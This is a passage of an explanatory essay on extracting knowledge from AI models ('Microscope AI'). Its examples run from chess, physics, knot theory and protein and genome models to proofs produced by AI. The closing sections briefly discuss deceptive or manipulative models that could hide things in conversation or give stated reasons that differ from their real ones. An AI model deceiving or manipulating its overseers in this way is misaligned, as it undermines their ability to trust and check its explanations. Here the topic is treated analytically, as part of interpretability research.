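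Choosing what to study can still be valuable. AlphaZero can produce an almost unlimited number of games, and a method that picks out a few dozen instructive positions could save a player years of searching. But the experiment doesn't show that using the vectors produced a better selection than a simpler method would have. The researchers could have given another group puzzles from positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, without using vectors to select or group them. If both groups had improved equally, the concept vectors would have added nothing to the teaching. The second group would also have helped to measure priming.

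Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so other researchers could try part of this comparison. But AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't repeat the whole method or check the standard error against the original data.

Some accounts of the study overstate what it showed. The summary of Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists the work among the field's key successes and describes the concepts as ones "that humans had never discovered". The study's novelty filter cannot establish that. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) more cautiously describes the study as a test of whether grandmasters could infer concepts from examples.

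Press and Golubev developed a method with nearly the opposite strengths. A language model proposes features of a chess position and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then uses them to explain in words why one move is better than another. It doesn't examine a chess engine's activations, and the researchers don't claim it reproduces the engine's reasoning.

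Because each feature is a program, anyone can test it on new positions. The best model's features scored 0.296 out of 1 in one such test, compared with 0.031 when the same model proposed features without the method. Fifteen titled players chose the method's explanations over the direct ones 59.9% of the time, although the margin of error included an even split. Many of the features were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops.

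## Extracting knowledge from scientific models, and the rival route through outputs

Microscope AI is meant for models of data that people want to understand, and scientific models fit that description better than a chess program does. They also face a harder test, because a claim about planets or proteins has to match the real world, whereas AlphaZero's own move served as the correct answer to each of the grandmasters' puzzles.

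### Turning a network into a formula

Physicists express knowledge compactly in equations, so one approach is to find an equation that computes roughly what part of a network computes. Symbolic regression searches combinations of variables, constants and operations for a formula that fits that part's inputs and outputs well without being too long.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used it to recover Newton's law of gravity. They trained a graph network, which treats objects as points and their interactions as links, on 30 years of data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, one component of the network computed a force from their separation and masses. The network then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by the body's mass to predict its acceleration. The masses were unknown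 at the start, and training fitted them together with the network's parameters.

The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of what this component took in and returned. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the best-scoring formula was

**F** = −*G* *M*₁*M*₂ **r** / *r*³

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the masses, *G* is a constant, **r** is the displacement between the bodies and *r* is its length. This is the familiar inverse-square law, because one factor of *r* cancels against the length of **r**. On three further years of orbits, the formula predicted better than the network it came from. When the researchers put it back into the network and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

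This was a rediscovery, and it relied on a good deal of prior knowledge. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so the component's output played the role of a force. They therefore knew where in the network to look and what kind of law to expect.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed what can happen without that help. Their transformer, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *r*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and applied symbolic regression to those predictions. The regression gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

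Part of the problem was how the transformer received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Even after Liu and colleagues fixed this, what their networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given 100 positions in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits, since probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost exactly (*r*² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two in effect learned Newton's explanation, since probes could read the force almost exactly but the ellipse less well.

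The Keplerian network made the better predictions. This complicates Microscope AI, because networks are trained to predict, and the best predictor may not contain the most general law. Liu and colleagues also found the forces only because they knew to look for them, which they acknowledge is a limit of probing.

The tools have since improved. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (*SymTorch*, 2026) released software that replaces components of a network with formulas, and used it to recover four force laws from simulated particles. In another test on a chaotic system, the extracted equations predicted new trajectories better than the original network did. Physicists already knew the laws behind all of these systems.

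The main new result comes from an older study, published by Cranmer and others in 2020. Tan and colleagues credit it with a previously unknown formula for the density of dark matter, which outperformed hand-designed formulas. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the formula came from a graph network and predicts dark matter concentration from the masses of nearby cosmic structures. The data came from a detailed simulation, so the formula is a new finding about simulated matter and a hypothesis about the real universe.

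### Pointing mathematicians to a pattern

Sometimes it is enough to identify the inputs a network relies on, a technique called attribution. Davies, Veličković and colleagues used it to study knots, which are closed loops in space, in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021). Mathematicians describe knots with several kinds of numbers. Some come from the geometry of the space around the knot, while others, such as the signature, come from a different branch of knot theory. A network trained on a large collection of knots could predict the signature from the geometric numbers far better than chance, which suggested a connection nobody had noticed.

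The researchers then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and three stood out. The mathematicians on the team combined these three into a single quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it was close to twice the signature. Their first version of the conjecture turned out to be false, but they proved a corrected one:

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

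Here *σ* is the signature of the knot *K*, vol is the volume of the space around it, inj measures how narrow that space becomes, and *c* is a constant.

This is a confirmed new finding, since the proof doesn't depend on the network. The network's contribution is less clear. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argued in a review of the paper that conventional statistics would probably have found the pattern. Either way, people came up with the concept, the conjecture and the proof, with a hint from the network.

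### Features inside biological models

Attribution works best when the inputs already mean something. The inputs to many biological models are the letters of a DNA or protein sequence, and a single letter means little. Researchers have therefore looked for more meaningful units inside these models, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations **z** as a combination of many features **f**, few of which are active at once:

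**f** = ReLU(**W**₁**z** + **b**₁)

**ẑ** = **W**₂**f** + **b**₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights **W** and constants **b** to minimise

‖**z** − **ẑ**‖² + *λ*‖**f**‖₁

The first term keeps the reconstruction **ẑ** close to the original activations. The second is an L1 penalty like the one on the chess probes, but here it pushes most features to zero. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, much like a concept vector, but researchers can find it without an example of the concept.

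Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They compared the features with the labels in a curated protein database. As many as 2,548 features in a single layer matched known concepts such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched known concepts, covering up to 15.

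These matches are rediscoveries, and they are the main evidence that the method works. The features that match no label are more interesting for Microscope AI. Simon and Zou used some features to fill in labels missing from the database. For features without a known meaning, they had a language model describe each one from proteins that activated it, then tested whether the description predicted the feature's activity on other proteins. A description that passes this test is good evidence about what the feature responds to, but it may reveal nothing new about how proteins work. It is also limited to words the language model already has, the same difficulty Schut and colleagues met in chess.

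Evo 2, a genome model released by the Arc Institute in 2025, gave similar results on a larger scale. Its developers trained it to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. They and Goodfire, an interpretability company, found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, and for parts of protein structure. The training task did not include labels for any of these.

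One Evo 2 feature responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their CRISPR immune system. This suggests the feature tracks viral origin rather than a particular arrangement of genes. The researchers checked such features against existing genome annotations, so these too are mostly rediscoveries.

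In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain disease, reported an apparently new finding from a model that could help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Prima Mente had trained the model on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The researchers found that much of the signal the model relied on came from the lengths of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, but the companies described them as a new class of marker for Alzheimer's. They then built a simpler classifier based on fragment lengths and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

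This case comes closest of all to the original proposal. The researchers started with a predictive model, looked inside it, and found an idea that doctors could state and use without the model. The idea is still a hypothesis with early support. The way a clinic stores and processes blood can also change the lengths of DNA fragments, so a difference between patients and healthy people could come from the clinic rather than the disease. Testing a second group reduces this worry, but ruling it out would take larger studies in which every sample is handled the same way.

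According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), extracting knowledge from scientific models takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific field itself, and few people have all three. Translating a model's internal signals into meaningful concepts is also still a critical bottleneck, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of important pixels doesn't show.

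In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, a position paper from November 2026, Gao, Huang and colleagues are more pessimistic about models of structured data, such as tables, graphs and time series. They know of no validated way to turn what these models capture into reliable explicit knowledge, and they call such extraction "largely absent". They accept that Lemos and colleagues recovered a real law, but consider the evidence narrow because such results depend on strong built-in assumptions.

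Gao and colleagues want researchers to ask separately whether an extracted rule matches the model, whether it matches the process that produced the data, and whether it still holds when someone intervenes. Simon and Zou's descriptions mainly address the first question. The Alzheimer's marker has some support on the second. Using fragment lengths for diagnosis doesn't require an answer to the third, but researchers looking for a treatment would need one.

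The verdict seems right about general methods. It is less damaging in fields that have their own way of confirming ideas, such as mathematics, where even an unreliable hint can lead to a theorem.

### Learning from what models produce

People can also learn from an AI system without looking inside it. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat a top champion, played a move against Lee Sedol on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn when young to play that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that players now find the move reasonable. He also describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study and use AlphaGo Zero's sequences.

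Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the wider effect in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves with no precedent in the records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

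The study can't separate the influence of AI from everything else that changed in professional Go. Since a program judged their play, players could also score well by memorising what programs do. But the data cover a whole profession over seven decades, compared with four people in the grandmaster study, and the players had no help from interpretability.

Outputs are even more useful in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof, so people don't have to trust the system that wrote it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that AI has sped up both the writing of proofs and their translation into a form that a computer can check. Human review has not kept pace. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao thinks many of them are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has yet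 offered to check the proof and vouch for it.

AI-generated proofs can also be cheap. Tao describes a test in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Nothing comparable exists for interpretability, which strengthens Hubinger's doubt that microscope AI can compete.

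### Does a correct answer teach anything?

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a case that tests how much people gain from such answers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had proved that a three-dimensional solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Days earlier, Tao had argued that solving such problems is mainly a proxy for developing understanding, and that a solution an autonomous system produced out of public view with enormous computing power would add almost no value to mathematics.

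The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is more than 100 pages long, though it begins with a physical description of the solution and an outline of the argument. Sunehag judges such a proof by whether it gives readers ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. Two papers were early signs that it might. One, posted the day after the release, used the theorem to prove a further result, and the other gave a more accessible account of part of the construction. But the first paper used a language model to inspect the proof, so people can evidently build on a result without understanding it much better themselves.

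Tao's essay explains why even a well-written proof can be hard to learn from. When people write proofs, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. AI systems can remove these signs, making hard steps look as easy as routine ones, and they reveal little about how they found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh's related worry that people who rely on these tools may lose direct experience of mathematical understanding.

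AI proofs may also take unfamiliar routes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which results each proof cites. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. A different route could teach mathematicians a new way of thinking, or it could just be harder to follow. A proof doesn't show why the system took a particular route, but looking inside the system might in principle explain it.

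### Asking the model to teach

A person who gets a poor explanation can also ask for a better one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models use conversation to teach people what the models have learned. The model would track what a user understands and aim its explanations slightly beyond what the user could work out alone.

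One of Kim and colleagues' examples is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would give a new chess concept an invented name, set puzzles suited to the player, and answer questions. The grandmasters had no such help. Kim and colleagues also point to a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts. This might ease the problem of describing a new idea using only words for old ones.

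So far this is a proposal, and no experiment has shown someone learning a superhuman concept through dialogue. Controlled comparisons would be difficult in such an experiment because each student's replies change the lesson.

The larger problem is that the model's explanations may not be trustworthy. Kim and colleagues say that their approach relies on a cooperative model, and that methods for inspecting internals may suit high-stakes safety work better, since a deceptive model could hide things in conversation. Even an honest model can be wrong about itself, and Gao and colleagues note that the reasons a language model states may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. False explanations matter little when people can check the claim independently, as with a formal proof, but in medicine or public policy a persuasive false account could take years to expose.

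Researchers have to run a model to look inside it, because activations exist only while the model processes an input. But they can run it on data they already have and ignore its outputs. To learn from outputs, they have to request new ones and read them, which gives a manipulative system the chance to influence them that Byrnes described. A proof checker removes the risk of accepting a false theorem, but it can't check the explanation that accompanies the theorem.

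The two routes could support each other. Kim and colleagues imagine researchers questioning a model while altering its activations, then comparing its explanations with the effects they observe. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it might not control. The comparison would be only as reliable as the researchers' interpretation of that evidence, so teaching by dialogue would still depend on progress in understanding the model's internals.
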